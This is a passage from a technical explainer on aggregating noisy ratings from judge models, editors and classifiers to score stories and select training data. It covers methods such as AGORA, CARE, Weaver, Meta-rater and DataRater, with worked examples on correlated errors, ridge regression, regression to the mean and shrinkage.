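If κ were 1 and Δ were 0.02, for example, the break-even point would be 50 items. When the judges are fairly similar, Δ is proportional to the square of how much their reliabilities vary, so halving the variation roughly quadruples the number of items needed. If all the judges were equally reliable, equal weights would be best. In Ahn's simulations, AGORA could beat a simple average without very large differences between judges. With only 25 items, it did so in at least 93% of trials when the standard deviation of the judges' reliabilities was at least 26% of their mean.

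Ahn then tested AGORA on ratings by language models, using 100 random panels of five models from a set of ten. The models rated news summaries (SummEval), replies in conversations (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings.

| Method | 50 summaries | All 1,600 summaries | 50 replies | 50 translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | .518 | .543 | .715 | .441 |
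| Trimmed mean | .536 | .558 | .718 | .439 |
| Dawid–Skene | .514 | .561 | .702 | .420 |
| GLAD | .510 | .537 | .718 | .445 |
| MACE | .528 | .540 | .718 | .443 |
| AGORA | .545 | .568 | .728 | .450 |

Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the mean on 50 summaries but better on all 1,600, as expected of a method that has to estimate so many numbers. AGORA did best at both sizes, but its lead was small. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest of the five ratings, got two-thirds of AGORA's gain on the 50 summaries without estimating anything. On the 50 translations, leaving out the judge that agreed least with the others scored .452, slightly better than AGORA. Someone with five judge models and 10,000 stories could reasonably start with a trimmed mean and check whether AGORA changes the ranking enough to matter.

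All these methods assume that the judges' errors are independent. AGORA still beat the mean in 96% of the panels that included two models from the same company, so mild violations of this assumption may do little harm. But Ahn acknowledges that the score reflects any bias all the judges share.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Suppose *k* judges each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of every two judges correlate at φ. Their average then has an error variance of (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. Independent judges would reach the same error variance with a panel of

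k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

members. This is the effective number of raters. As the panel grows, it approaches a limit of 1/φ.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| .2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| .4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| .8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ for nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer. The models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at .391 on average, so the effective number of judges was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. With only the first five judges, it was 1.96.

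All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, and unanimous verdicts would have been right about 99.98% of the time.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses. The bottom row shows the estimated accuracy of a majority vote if judges with these error rates made their errors independently.

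| | MNLI (main test) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

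More sophisticated weighting hardly helped, even when Kohli used the right answers to measure each judge's accuracy. If most of the judges make the same mistake on an item, shifting weight among them rarely changes the verdict. The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four datasets, but finding that judge also requires the right answers. On the main test, the majority vote matched the best judge, and using it doesn't require knowing which judge is best.

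Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Errors correlated at about .44 for two models from the same company and .39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation, .60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect. Asking the models to reason before answering increased the correlation and reduced the effective number to 1.94.

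Human raters seem to be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten people would amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective raters on the three language datasets. But the comparison favours people because it counts the answer most people chose as correct, even if that answer is a mistake. Kohli also drew the ten human labels at random for each item, so the estimate can't reflect lasting habits that particular people share.

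These tasks all have a majority or agreed answer, but literary merit often has neither, so the figure of two effective votes may not apply to stories. To measure φ for stories, one could subtract the average rating of a group of editors from each judge model's ratings and correlate the differences across judges. This works only if the editors' average is very reliable, because any error in it enters every difference. Suppose five judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the editors' average has an error variance of 0.5. The differences will correlate at 0.5 / 1.5 = .33, and the panel will seem to contain 2.1 independent judges instead of five.

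### Weights for overlapping errors

If we know how the raters' errors correlate, we can calculate the best weights. Suppose two judge models and an editor rate each story. All three are equally sensitive to quality, each with an error variance of 1. The two models' errors correlate at .8, and the editor's errors are independent of theirs.

The average of the two models has an error variance of (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9, so the second model adds very little. The best weights for two independent measurements are inversely proportional to their error variances. The pair therefore gets 1/0.9 and the editor gets 1/1, which become 0.53 and 0.47 after dividing by their sum. Each model gets half of the pair's weight, or 0.26.

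| Method | First model | Second model | Editor | Error variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.511 |
| Average the models, then average with the editor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Best weights | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.474 |

Averaging similar raters first, as the previous section recommended, gets almost the whole benefit without knowing the exact correlation. This matters more as the number of similar raters grows. With five such models and one editor, equal weights give an error variance of 0.611, higher than the 0.511 for two models and one editor, because the three extra models dilute the editor's rating. The best weights would bring the error variance down to 0.457.

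Weights that account for correlations between judges' errors are risky when those correlations are uncertain. Suppose one judge has an error variance of 1, another has an error variance of 4, and their errors correlate at .8. The best weights are then 1.33 and −0.33. The weaker judge gets a negative weight because its rating is mainly useful for estimating and subtracting the error it shares with the better judge. These weights reduce the error variance to 0.8, from 1 for the better judge alone. But if the true correlation is only .4, the same weights give an error variance of 1.51, which is worse than using the better judge alone.

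Kohli found a similar failure on AlphaNLI, where weights based on the measured correlations did worse than a simple majority vote. On RewardBench, weighting this way closed 20.6% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

### Separating quality from shared bias

For stories, the correlations between judges' errors are usually unknown, because two judges can agree by sharing a bias as well as by recognizing quality. Zhao and colleagues designed CARE to separate these two sources of agreement using the whole pattern of correlations among many judges.

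CARE divides that pattern into two parts. The first is direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. The second is a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One of these factors should be quality, and the others are shared biases. For numerical ratings, CARE assumes the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. A second version, for verdicts such as good or poor, uses patterns among three groups of judges at a time, which contain information that pairs do not.

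CARE's results depend on whether quality is the strongest factor in the judge models' agreement. It may well be on an open website with many terrible stories. But on a shortlist of competent stories that range from 300 to 5,000 words, a shared bias toward length could explain more of the agreement. CARE would then treat length as quality and quality as a bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated texts to identify the right factor when there is any doubt.

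CARE was tested with panels of 11 to 20 small language models. On all six datasets with numerical ratings, it came closer to the human ratings than any of the four simpler methods tested. The largest reported reduction in error is 26.8%, on the UltraFeedback dataset, but this is relative to a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine numerical ratings. Relative to the plain average, the reduction was 9% on that dataset and averaged 17% across all six.

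On six datasets of verdicts and preferences, the outcome depended on which version they used.

| Dataset | Plain average | CARE, numerical version | CARE, version for verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.0% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

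CARE's version for verdicts beat the plain average on every dataset, while its numerical version did worse than the average on three. Zhao and colleagues count CARE as the best method on five of the six datasets, but they use whichever version did better on each, and someone without an answer key wouldn't know which that was. On the sixth, PKU-SAFER, MACE did slightly better than both versions.

CARE may also need more judges and items than a small project has. In Ahn's test with five judges and 50 summaries, it scored .518, the same as the mean. Kohli expects CARE to face the same limit as other weighting methods, but did not test it.

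CARE can still help identify a possible shared bias. Zhao and colleagues correlated each hidden factor other than quality with visible features of the text in a set of peer reviews. One hidden factor correlated at .49 with length. A builder could do the same for stories and then correct for length directly.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses an Ising model to represent the links between judges directly, so two judges who tend to agree regardless of the truth count for less than two independent votes. In its general form, such a model must estimate a parameter for every pair of judges, or 36 for a panel of nine, so it suits large collections of ratings better than sets of a few hundred.

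### Adding a few labels

Someone without a full answer key may still be able to label a few texts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a method that combines such labels with the agreement among judges on unlabelled texts. Weaver first turns every score into a yes or a no and discards judges that seem uninformative. It uses a small labelled set, 1% of the data, to estimate how many of the texts are good.

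Agreement then reveals the judges' accuracy. If a share *p* of the texts are good, and judge *i* passes a share aᵢ of the good texts and bᵢ of the bad ones, two judges with independent errors will both pass a share

p · aᵢ · aⱼ + (1 − p) · bᵢ · bⱼ

For example, suppose half of the stories are good and two equally accurate judges each pass half of all stories. If 34% of the stories pass both judges, each judge must be right 80% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. If the judges were guessing, only 25% would pass both. Weaver finds the accuracies that best fit all pairs of judges at once, then combines the votes with Bayes' rule as Dawid–Skene does.

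Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver to pick the right answer from a language model's 100 attempts at each question in mathematics, science and general knowledge. With 33 judge and reward models, it picked a right answer 87.7% of the time on average. Choosing the most common answer succeeded 72.2% of the time, and averaging the scores of ten leading reward models succeeded 69.1% of the time. The gains shrank as the researchers added judges, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. All the questions had a right answer, so the results don't show how well Weaver would work on matters of taste.

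A separate test on visual design shows how much the results depend on the judges. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) wanted to recognise room plans and posters that matched a written description. They had a language model write 50 small checking programs for each of 26 tasks, and a person labelled about ten examples per task. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of accepted designs that matched the description with the share of matching designs that were accepted.

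| Judges | Weaver | Majority vote | Regression on the labels | Best judge on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs, rooms | .84 | .79 | .77 | .79 |
| Checking programs, posters | .79 | .62 | .69 | .74 |
| Language models, rooms | .25 | .49 | .11 | .43 |
| Language models, posters | .21 | .21 | .21 | .23 |

With the checking programs, Weaver was best or tied for best on 18 of the 26 tasks. But it had failed until Zhang and colleagues added a stricter filter, which used the ten labels to remove programs that performed badly. When language models judged room plans, Weaver did much worse than a majority vote. Most of these judges were probably too inaccurate for their agreement to be informative.

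Fitting weights directly to ten labels was unreliable, and regression was the worst of the four methods on nine tasks. Someone with only ten expert verdicts on stories would probably do better to use them to identify clearly bad judge models, then average the rest within groups of similar raters.

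## Learning the weights from an outcome

Ten expert verdicts are too few to fit weights, but a few hundred can be enough to choose the weights that best predict an outcome. The outcome may be a set of trusted human ratings or the performance of a language model after training on the selected text. Weights learned from one may be of little use for predicting the other.

### Regression on expert ratings

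Suppose a panel of editors has rated some of the 10,000 stories, and every story already has its votes, judge models' ratings and other signals. With everything in standard scores, linear regression finds the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₁xᵢ₁ − w₂xᵢ₂ − …)²

where yᵢ is the panel's rating of story *i* and the *x*s are its signals. The weighted sum can then score stories that the panel never read. The regression also works out each signal's direction, which equal weights can't do. If the editors tend to prefer shorter sentences, sentence length gets a negative weight.

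Closely related signals make the weights unstable. Take two judge models whose ratings correlate with each other at .90, and suppose each really correlates with the panel's ratings at .50. The best weights are then 0.26 for each. In a sample of 50 rated stories, chance might make the two correlations with the panel .53 and .47. (A gap at least that large would appear in more than a quarter of such samples.) For two signals, the first weight is

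w₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the signals' correlations with the panel and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. This gives 0.56 for the first judge and −0.04 for the second, so the regression discards a judge that is exactly as good as the other. Another sample might do the reverse. The two judges agree so closely that only the few stories on which they differ help to tell which is better.

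Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₁xᵢ₁ − w₂xᵢ₂ − …)² + nk(w₁² + w₂² + …)

where *n* is the number of rated stories and *k* is the strength of the penalty. This pulls all the weights towards zero, but it pulls hardest on differences that the data barely support. With *k* = 0.2, it keeps 90% of the two judges' average weight and only a third of the gap between them.

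| Method | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights, if we knew the true correlations | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary regression on the sample | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Ridge regression, *k* = 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Ridge regression, *k* = 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to each signal's own correlation with the panel, so strong ridge regression gives nearly equal weights here. The usual way to choose *k* is to fit the weights on four-fifths of the rated stories, predict the ratings of the remaining fifth, repeat this for each fifth, and keep the *k* with the smallest error.

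The unstable weights hardly affect the ranking in this example. On new stories, the score from ordinary regression would correlate with the panel's ratings at .50, and the equal-weight score at .51. But the loss in accuracy from unstable weights grows with the number of signals, and the weights are a poor guide to which judge is better.

### How many ratings to collect

On new stories, each fitted weight costs roughly (1 − R²)/n of the variance explained, where R² is the share that the best possible weights would explain. Equal weights cost a fixed amount Δ, however many stories the panel rates. With *m* signals, fitting therefore becomes the better choice at about

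n = m(1 − R²) / Δ

Suppose there are six signals, and the best weights would explain 40% of the variance in the panel's ratings, compared with 36% for equal weights. The break-even point is then 6 × 0.60 / 0.04 = 90 rated stories, or 15 per signal, which is at the lower end of the range that Dawes gave. If equal weights would explain 38%, the break-even point rises to 180 stories. Ridge regression usually lowers these numbers somewhat, so a few hundred rated stories is a reasonable target for six signals.

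Learning the weights takes fewer ratings in total when many stories get one rating each than when a few stories get many. If the 90 stories in this example had eight ratings each, for a reliability of .80, that would be 720 ratings. A single editor's rating, with a reliability of .34, contains more random error, which reduces the explained shares from 40% and 36% to 17% and 15.3%. The break-even point rises to 293 stories, but they need only 293 ratings. The regression averages out the editors' random errors across stories, as long as the stories go to editors at random. The stories set aside for testing still need several ratings each.

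Regression reproduces the panel's biases along with its taste, and more ratings won't remove a bias that the editors share.

### Meta-rater, step by step

When the criterion is usefulness for training, individual texts have no ratings to predict, because one extra document changes a model too little to measure the effect reliably. In Meta-rater, Zhuang and colleagues therefore compared whole selections of text. They gave 25 scores to every document in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens. Eleven were text statistics such as word count, three measured resemblance to books, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and eleven came from classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu and the four QuRating criteria.

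The procedure had six steps:

1. Draw a random set of 25 weights.
2. Score every document by its weighted sum and keep the top-scoring ones.
3. Train a trial model with 18 million parameters on half a billion tokens of the selection, which took about six minutes.
4. Measure the trial model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) on a separate validation set.
5. Repeat this 256 times, then fit a regression that predicts the loss from the weights. The regression combines many small decision trees, so it can capture effects that aren't linear.
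6. Use the regression to predict the loss for a much larger number of random weightings, and average the few with the lowest predictions.

They then used the final weights to select 30 billion tokens and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. The table gives average scores on eight tests.

| Text selected by | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.78 |
| Plain mean of all 25 scores | 44.65 |
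| Plain mean of the 11 classifiers | 45.49 |
| Random choice, with twice as much text | 45.70 |
| Writing style alone | 45.83 |
| Educational value alone (best single rater) | 46.16 |
| Learned weights, 128 trial models | 45.92 |
| Learned weights, 256 trial models | **47.01** |
| Learned weights, 512 trial models | 47.28 |

Each figure seems to come from a single training run, since Zhuang and colleagues report no repeat runs or measure of variation. In GneissWeb, scores for similar models had standard deviations of up to 0.53 points between runs. The lead of 2.36 points over the plain mean is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The lead of 0.85 points over the best single rater is less certain, and it was only 0.45 for a model with 178 million parameters and 0.07 for one with 407 million.

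The number of trial models matters for the same reason as the number of expert ratings. Each trial model supplies one observation, so 128 trial models give about five observations per weight, 256 give about ten, and 512 give about 20. With 128, the learned weights did slightly worse than educational value alone. The size of the trial models seems to matter less. Repeating the procedure with trial models of 46 million parameters produced a selection that overlapped with the original by 94.6%.

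### Larger models and the cost of rating

The learned weights also beat random selection with larger models. A model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored 54.71 with the learned weights and 52.98 with random text. For a model with 7.2 billion parameters, trained on 150 billion tokens, the published averages are 55.24 and 52.12. The 52.12 for random text looks like an error, because that model's results on the three groups of tests average 52.88. An earlier version by Zhuang and colleagues gives 52.88 for a different model whose results average 52.12, so the two numbers were probably swapped. If so, the gain is 2.36 points rather than 3.12.

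Neither of the larger experiments compared learned weights with the plain mean or the best single rater. The results support selecting text by quality, but they don't show that learned weights improve on those simpler methods at that scale. On random text, the 7.2-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller one despite having more text, so something besides data quality affected these scores.

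Learning the weights was cheap, but producing the 25 scores was not. The next table counts arithmetic operations, in units of 10¹⁹.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training and testing the trial models | 0.18 |
| Rating all documents with the four QuRating classifiers | 6.18 |
| Rating all documents with all 11 classifiers | 33.02 |
| Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model | 23.40 |
| Training the 3.3-billion-parameter model | 198.00 |

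For one small model, rating the documents took 1.4 times as much compute as training. Selecting by educational value alone would have taken at most 29.6 units including training, compared with 56.6 for the full method, but would have scored 0.85 points lower. These figures seem to leave out the ratings by a 70-billion-parameter model that four of the classifiers learned from. Those ratings probably took at least as much compute again. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, however, the classifiers' ratings took only 17% as much compute as training, and anyone can reuse them.

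### What a weight of 0.05% means

Educational value received the largest weight, 5.64%, and writing style the smallest, 0.05%. Selecting by style alone still scored 45.83, which is 2.05 points above random selection and slightly above FineWeb-Edu, whose weight was 4.93%, so the low weight does not mean that good style is worthless in training data. Zhuang and colleagues note that the low weight agrees with QuRating's finding that selecting for style was no better than random selection, but their own result for style is clearly better than random.

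A weight measures what a signal adds when the other 24 are already in the sum. Well-written pages may also tend to be readable and educational, in which case style adds little to the other signals. In the ridge example, the second judge got a weight of −0.04 for the same reason, although it was as good as the first.

The weights also depend on the outcome. Zhuang and colleagues chose them to reduce the trial models' loss on a validation set, whose texts they don't identify. They then tested the larger models on eight multiple-choice tests. Four are about science, and none measures how well a model writes.

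Choosing a different outcome would change which signals get the most weight. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that selecting for style gave the lowest perplexity of any criterion in QuRating. In Meta-rater, selecting text that resembled books scored 46.93 on common-sense reasoning, the highest of any method, compared with 45.41 for the learned weights. However, it did worse than random selection on reading comprehension. Someone who cared only about common-sense reasoning would therefore have put much more weight on resemblance to books.

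### Why the plain mean did so badly

Meta-rater is weaker evidence against equal weights than it appears, because its learned weights are themselves nearly equal. Equal weighting would give each signal 4%, and 22 of the 25 learned weights lie between 3.68% and 5.64%. Only style, cleanliness and average word length fall well below that range. If the signals were unrelated and on the same scale, the sum with learned weights and the unweighted sum would correlate at .95. Averaging the best few weightings probably helped make the weights similar, because it pulls a weight towards 4% where the regression predicts similar results for higher and lower values.

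The more likely problem is that the plain mean didn't meet the conditions under which equal weights are safe. Zhuang and colleagues blame the different distributions of the scores, and they don't mention putting the signals on a common scale. A word count can run into the thousands, while a share of characters never exceeds 1. If they added the raw numbers, a few signals would dominate the sum, as votes did for story A, and the percentages would be a poor measure of each signal's real influence.

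Some signals may also have had the wrong sign. All 25 learned weights are positive, and the weight on the share of words that contain no letters is tied for second-highest. A high share usually indicates a page of numbers or symbols. Unless the researchers reversed this signal first, both the plain mean and the learned sum gave such pages higher scores.

Many of the signals were also redundant. Word count, number of sentences and variety of vocabulary correlated with each other above .85, and the three resemblance scores correlated with each other above .95. Together, the text statistics and resemblance scores made up 56% of the plain mean, and leaving them out raised its result from 44.65 to 45.49. But their share rose to about 60% under the learned weights, so reducing this redundancy was not why learning succeeded.

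A fairer test of equal weights would first standardise the signals, orient them so that higher always means better, and average the near-duplicates. Zhuang and colleagues don't report such a comparison. In FIRE, which did align its raters, the alignment mattered far more than the raters' individual weights. Anyone with a similar set of signals should make these corrections first and use the equally weighted result as the baseline for judging learned weights.

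### Different weights for different subjects

Meta-rater uses the same weights for every document, although a signal that works well for news may work badly for fiction. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QuaDMix*, sorted web text into 26 subjects and learned separate weights for each. For a document in subject *m*, the score is

α₁ₘ · σ(q₁) + α₂ₘ · σ(q₂) + α₃ₘ · σ(q₃)

where the *q*s are scores from three classifiers and σ here is a function that puts them on one scale. Four more numbers per subject control how often documents of each quality appear in the training data. That makes 7 × 26 = 182 numbers to learn, so Liu and colleagues trained 3,000 trial models with a million parameters each. At about an hour on one GPU per model, the search took some 3,000 GPU hours, more than the 2,300 or so for the final model with 530 million parameters.

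The final model averaged 39.0 on nine tests, compared with 32.3 for random selection and 37.4 for the best single classifier. Pooling the documents that each of the three classifiers ranked highest gave 36.0, a lower average than two of the classifiers achieved alone.

QuaDMix also gives direct evidence that the result depends on the validation set. Liu and colleagues first used general instructions and answers as validation text. When they replaced these with practice questions from five of the tests, the average score rose to 39.5. The learned settings then drew much more heavily on pages about health and science, and less on pages about sports and computers. The tests contain more questions to which health and science pages are relevant, so the shift presumably doesn't mean that those pages are better written.

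### Learning a value for each document

Meta-rater and QuaDMix can only reweight signals that someone has already chosen. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a model with 50 million parameters to score the text itself. They gave it batches of documents, and turned its score φ(x) for each document into a share of the batch:

weight of x = exp(φ(x)) / Σ exp(φ(x′))

Two documents with scores of 2 and 0 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A second language model then took a couple of training steps on the weighted batch, and Calian and colleagues measured its loss on held-out text. They traced back through the training steps to calculate how slightly different scores would have changed that loss, then adjusted the rater to reduce the loss. Learning the rater took 58.4% as much compute as training one billion-parameter model, but developers can reuse the rater for many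 models.

The benefit depended on how clean the collection already was. On the Pile, a lightly filtered collection, discarding 75% of the text worked best, raising a billion-parameter model's accuracy at choosing the right continuation of a passage from 41.5% to 46.2%. On C4, which has much stricter filters, discarding only 10% worked best, and accuracy rose from 50.3% to 50.8%. The lowest-rated documents included scanning errors, wrongly encoded characters and lists of numbers, which would be rare in a collection of edited fiction.

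In these experiments, the held-out text came from the same unfiltered collection as the training text, yet discarding three-quarters of that collection helped the model predict it. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this happens because clean text is easier to learn from, and that the advantage would disappear if training were perfect. When Calian and colleagues instead used conversations chosen by people as the held-out text, the rater strongly favoured forums, question-and-answer pages and podcasts.

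### Influence on a target

Another family of methods estimates how much one training step on a document would reduce the loss on some target text. Each text has a gradient, a list of numbers that says how its loss would change if each of the model's parameters rose slightly. In the simplest form,

reduction in target loss ≈ η · (g_target · g_document)

where η is the size of the training step and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and the target's gradient is (2, 1). A document with gradient (1, 1) gets 2 + 1 = 3, so training on it should help. A document with gradient (−1, 1) gets −1, so training on it should do slight harm.

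Computing a gradient for every candidate document takes about as much compute as training on all of them. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) avoids this by computing influence only for documents the model is already training on. It converts these influence values to ranks, because extreme values would distort the next step, a ridge regression that predicts the ranks from each document's embedding. It then applies the regression to new candidates. The procedure adds about 5.6% overhead to training. In tests with models of 124 million and 720 million parameters, it beat random selection and several earlier influence-based methods.

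One of those earlier methods, MATES, did no better than random selection in Meta-rater's tests (43.79 against 43.78). Fan and Jaggi also cite a 2023 finding that the gains from choosing data during training mostly disappear once you count the compute spent on choosing it. Their own method is less affected by this problem because it uses little compute.

| Method | What it learns | Source of the learning signal | Does a document's value change during training? |
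|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-rater | 25 weights | Loss of 256 trial models | No |
| QuaDMix | Weights and sampling rates for 26 subjects | Loss of 3,000 trial models | No |
| DataRater | A model that scores text directly | Held-out loss after a few training steps | No |
| DAiSy | Weights on the numbers in an embedding | Match between document and target gradients | Yes |

DAiSy's values therefore resemble a quality score less than the others do. A document may be valuable early in training and nearly useless later, once the model has learned what it contains. *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training* (2025) also accounts for the stage of training, and gives its highest scores to examples that reduce the loss most when they come late.

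Someone could apply any of these methods to fiction by using admired stories as the validation or target text. A story's value would then be how much it helps a model predict those stories word by word. Stories would probably score well for sharing the admired stories' period, genre and vocabulary as well as for merit, and a brilliant story unlike any of them might score badly. For finding the best of 10,000 stories, ridge regression on a few hundred expert ratings is cheaper and measures literary merit more directly.

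## Selecting training examples with a noisy score

Once every story has a quality score, the simplest way to pick 100 of the 10,000 is to take the 100 with the highest scores. These stories will be better than average, but not as good as their scores suggest. A story can get a very high score by being very good or by having errors in its favour, and most stories at the top have some of both.

### Why the top of a ranking disappoints

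Suppose that score and quality both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If they correlate at ρ, a story with score *s* has an expected quality of

E[q | s] = ρs

The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If score and quality correlate at .5, the stories with the top 1% of scores average only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean on quality, and at .7 they average 1.87. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects scores with learned weights, such as Meta-rater's, as much as it affects plain averages.

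| Share kept | Average score | Average quality, ρ = .5 | Average quality, ρ = .7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 2.36 |

Selecting by score also misses most of the very best stories. With a correlation of .5, only about 13 of the 100 best stories are among the 100 with the highest scores. With a correlation of .7, about 27 are.

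A second round of ratings shows how much of a high score was luck. If all the error is random, a score that correlates .5 with quality has a reliability of .25, so the same 100 stories would average only 0.67 in the second round. But a bias would raise the same stories' scores again.

Averaging two rounds of ratings for all 10,000 stories would raise the correlation to .63 and the average quality of the top 100 to 1.69. Rating only the top 1,000 again takes a tenth as many new ratings and gets most of the benefit, because about 90 of the 100 stories with the best two-round averages would be in that top 1,000.

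### Texts with few ratings

An average of few ratings contains more random error, so the top and bottom of a ranking by plain averages fill up with stories that few people have rated.

Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each story's average towards the average of the whole collection, and pulling hardest where there are few ratings. For a story with *n* ratings,

estimate = (n × story's average + m × overall average) / (n + m)

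where m = (1 − r) / r, and *r* is the reliability of a single rating. In effect, every story starts with *m* imaginary ratings at the overall average.

Suppose two readers each give one story a 5, and two hundred readers give another an average of 4.6. The overall average is 3.5 and a single rating has a reliability of .20, so *m* is 4.

| Story | Plain average | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
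| Two ratings | 5.0 | (2 × 5 + 4 × 3.5) / 6 = 4.00 |
| Two hundred ratings | 4.6 | (200 × 4.6 + 4 × 3.5) / 204 = 4.58 |

The first story would need 11 ratings of 5 in a row to overtake the second. Shrinkage lowers its score because two ratings are weak evidence, but it may still be the better story, and a builder who suspects so should have more readers rate it. If every story has the same number of ratings, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged.

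A builder can also shrink each story's score towards the average for its genre. This is more accurate if genres really differ in quality, but if the raters are prejudiced against ghost stories, it applies their prejudice to every ghost story with few ratings.

### Four ways to use the score

| Method | What happens to low-scoring text | Effect when text is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | The builder discards it | Leaves little text, so the model must repeat it many times |
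| Sampling | Some of it gets in | Keeps more variety, but still leaves text out |
| Weighting | All of it stays, with less influence | Uses everything, at the full cost of processing it |
| Labelling | All of it stays, marked as low quality | Uses everything, if each label has enough examples |

A cut-off is easy to explain and saves the most computing. But it treats a story just above the line and one just below it as completely different, although their scores are too close to show which is better.

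When texts are sampled by score, a higher score makes a text more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it a place. QuRating sampled documents with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the standardized score and τ is the temperature. A temperature near zero amounts to a strict cut-off, and a very high one to random choice. If the scores are normally distributed, a small sample drawn this way averages 1/τ standard deviations above the overall average, which is only half a standard deviation at τ = 2, the best setting in the paper's tests. Yet when texts were chosen for educational value, models trained on this sample matched those trained with a strict cut-off on practical tests (both averaged 46.7, against 44.9 for random choice) and predicted ordinary text much better. When texts were chosen for writing style, the strict cut-off scored 43.4, worse than random choice, and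 sampling scored 45.0.

A related approach repeats good text more often than middling text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of web text within each topic and repeating the best up to seven times. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, this beat a plain cut-off at every level of repetition tried. *K2-V2* (2025) describes weighting documents by how many copies of them were found on the web. Because copies are only indirect evidence of quality, the 2025 scheme uses a few fixed levels, from triple weight for documents with a handful of copies to tenfold weight for those with over a thousand. A few broad levels are also sensible for a noisy literary score, because small differences in it mean little.

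Weighting keeps every text but multiplies its effect on the model:

loss = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on text *i* and wᵢ is the text's weight. If the weights are exp(s/τ) with τ = 2, 10,000 stories carry about as much information as 7,800 equally weighted ones. With τ = 1, they carry only about as much as 3,700. Very unequal weights therefore also reduce the effective amount of data, and training on a story with a tiny weight still takes as much computation as training on one with full weight.

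The last method is to keep the text and tell the model how good it is. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate documents from 1 to 5 and put a label from "low" to "high" in front of each. The model learns what text of each grade looks like, and users can then ask for text with a good grade. A 7.5-billion-parameter model given further training with labels on part of its data averaged 53.1 on eight tests when given a label at test time, compared with 46.8 for ordinary training. Without the label it also scored 46.8, so the whole gain depended on using the label at test time, and part of it may come from choosing the best label after seeing the results.

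That best label was "medium-high", not "high". In a separate experiment on computer code, "medium-low" did best on both tests. Only about 3.5% of the code earned the top grade, and Cui and colleagues found that this code leaned towards a narrow, templated style. The same could happen with fiction if the top label went to 100 similar stories.

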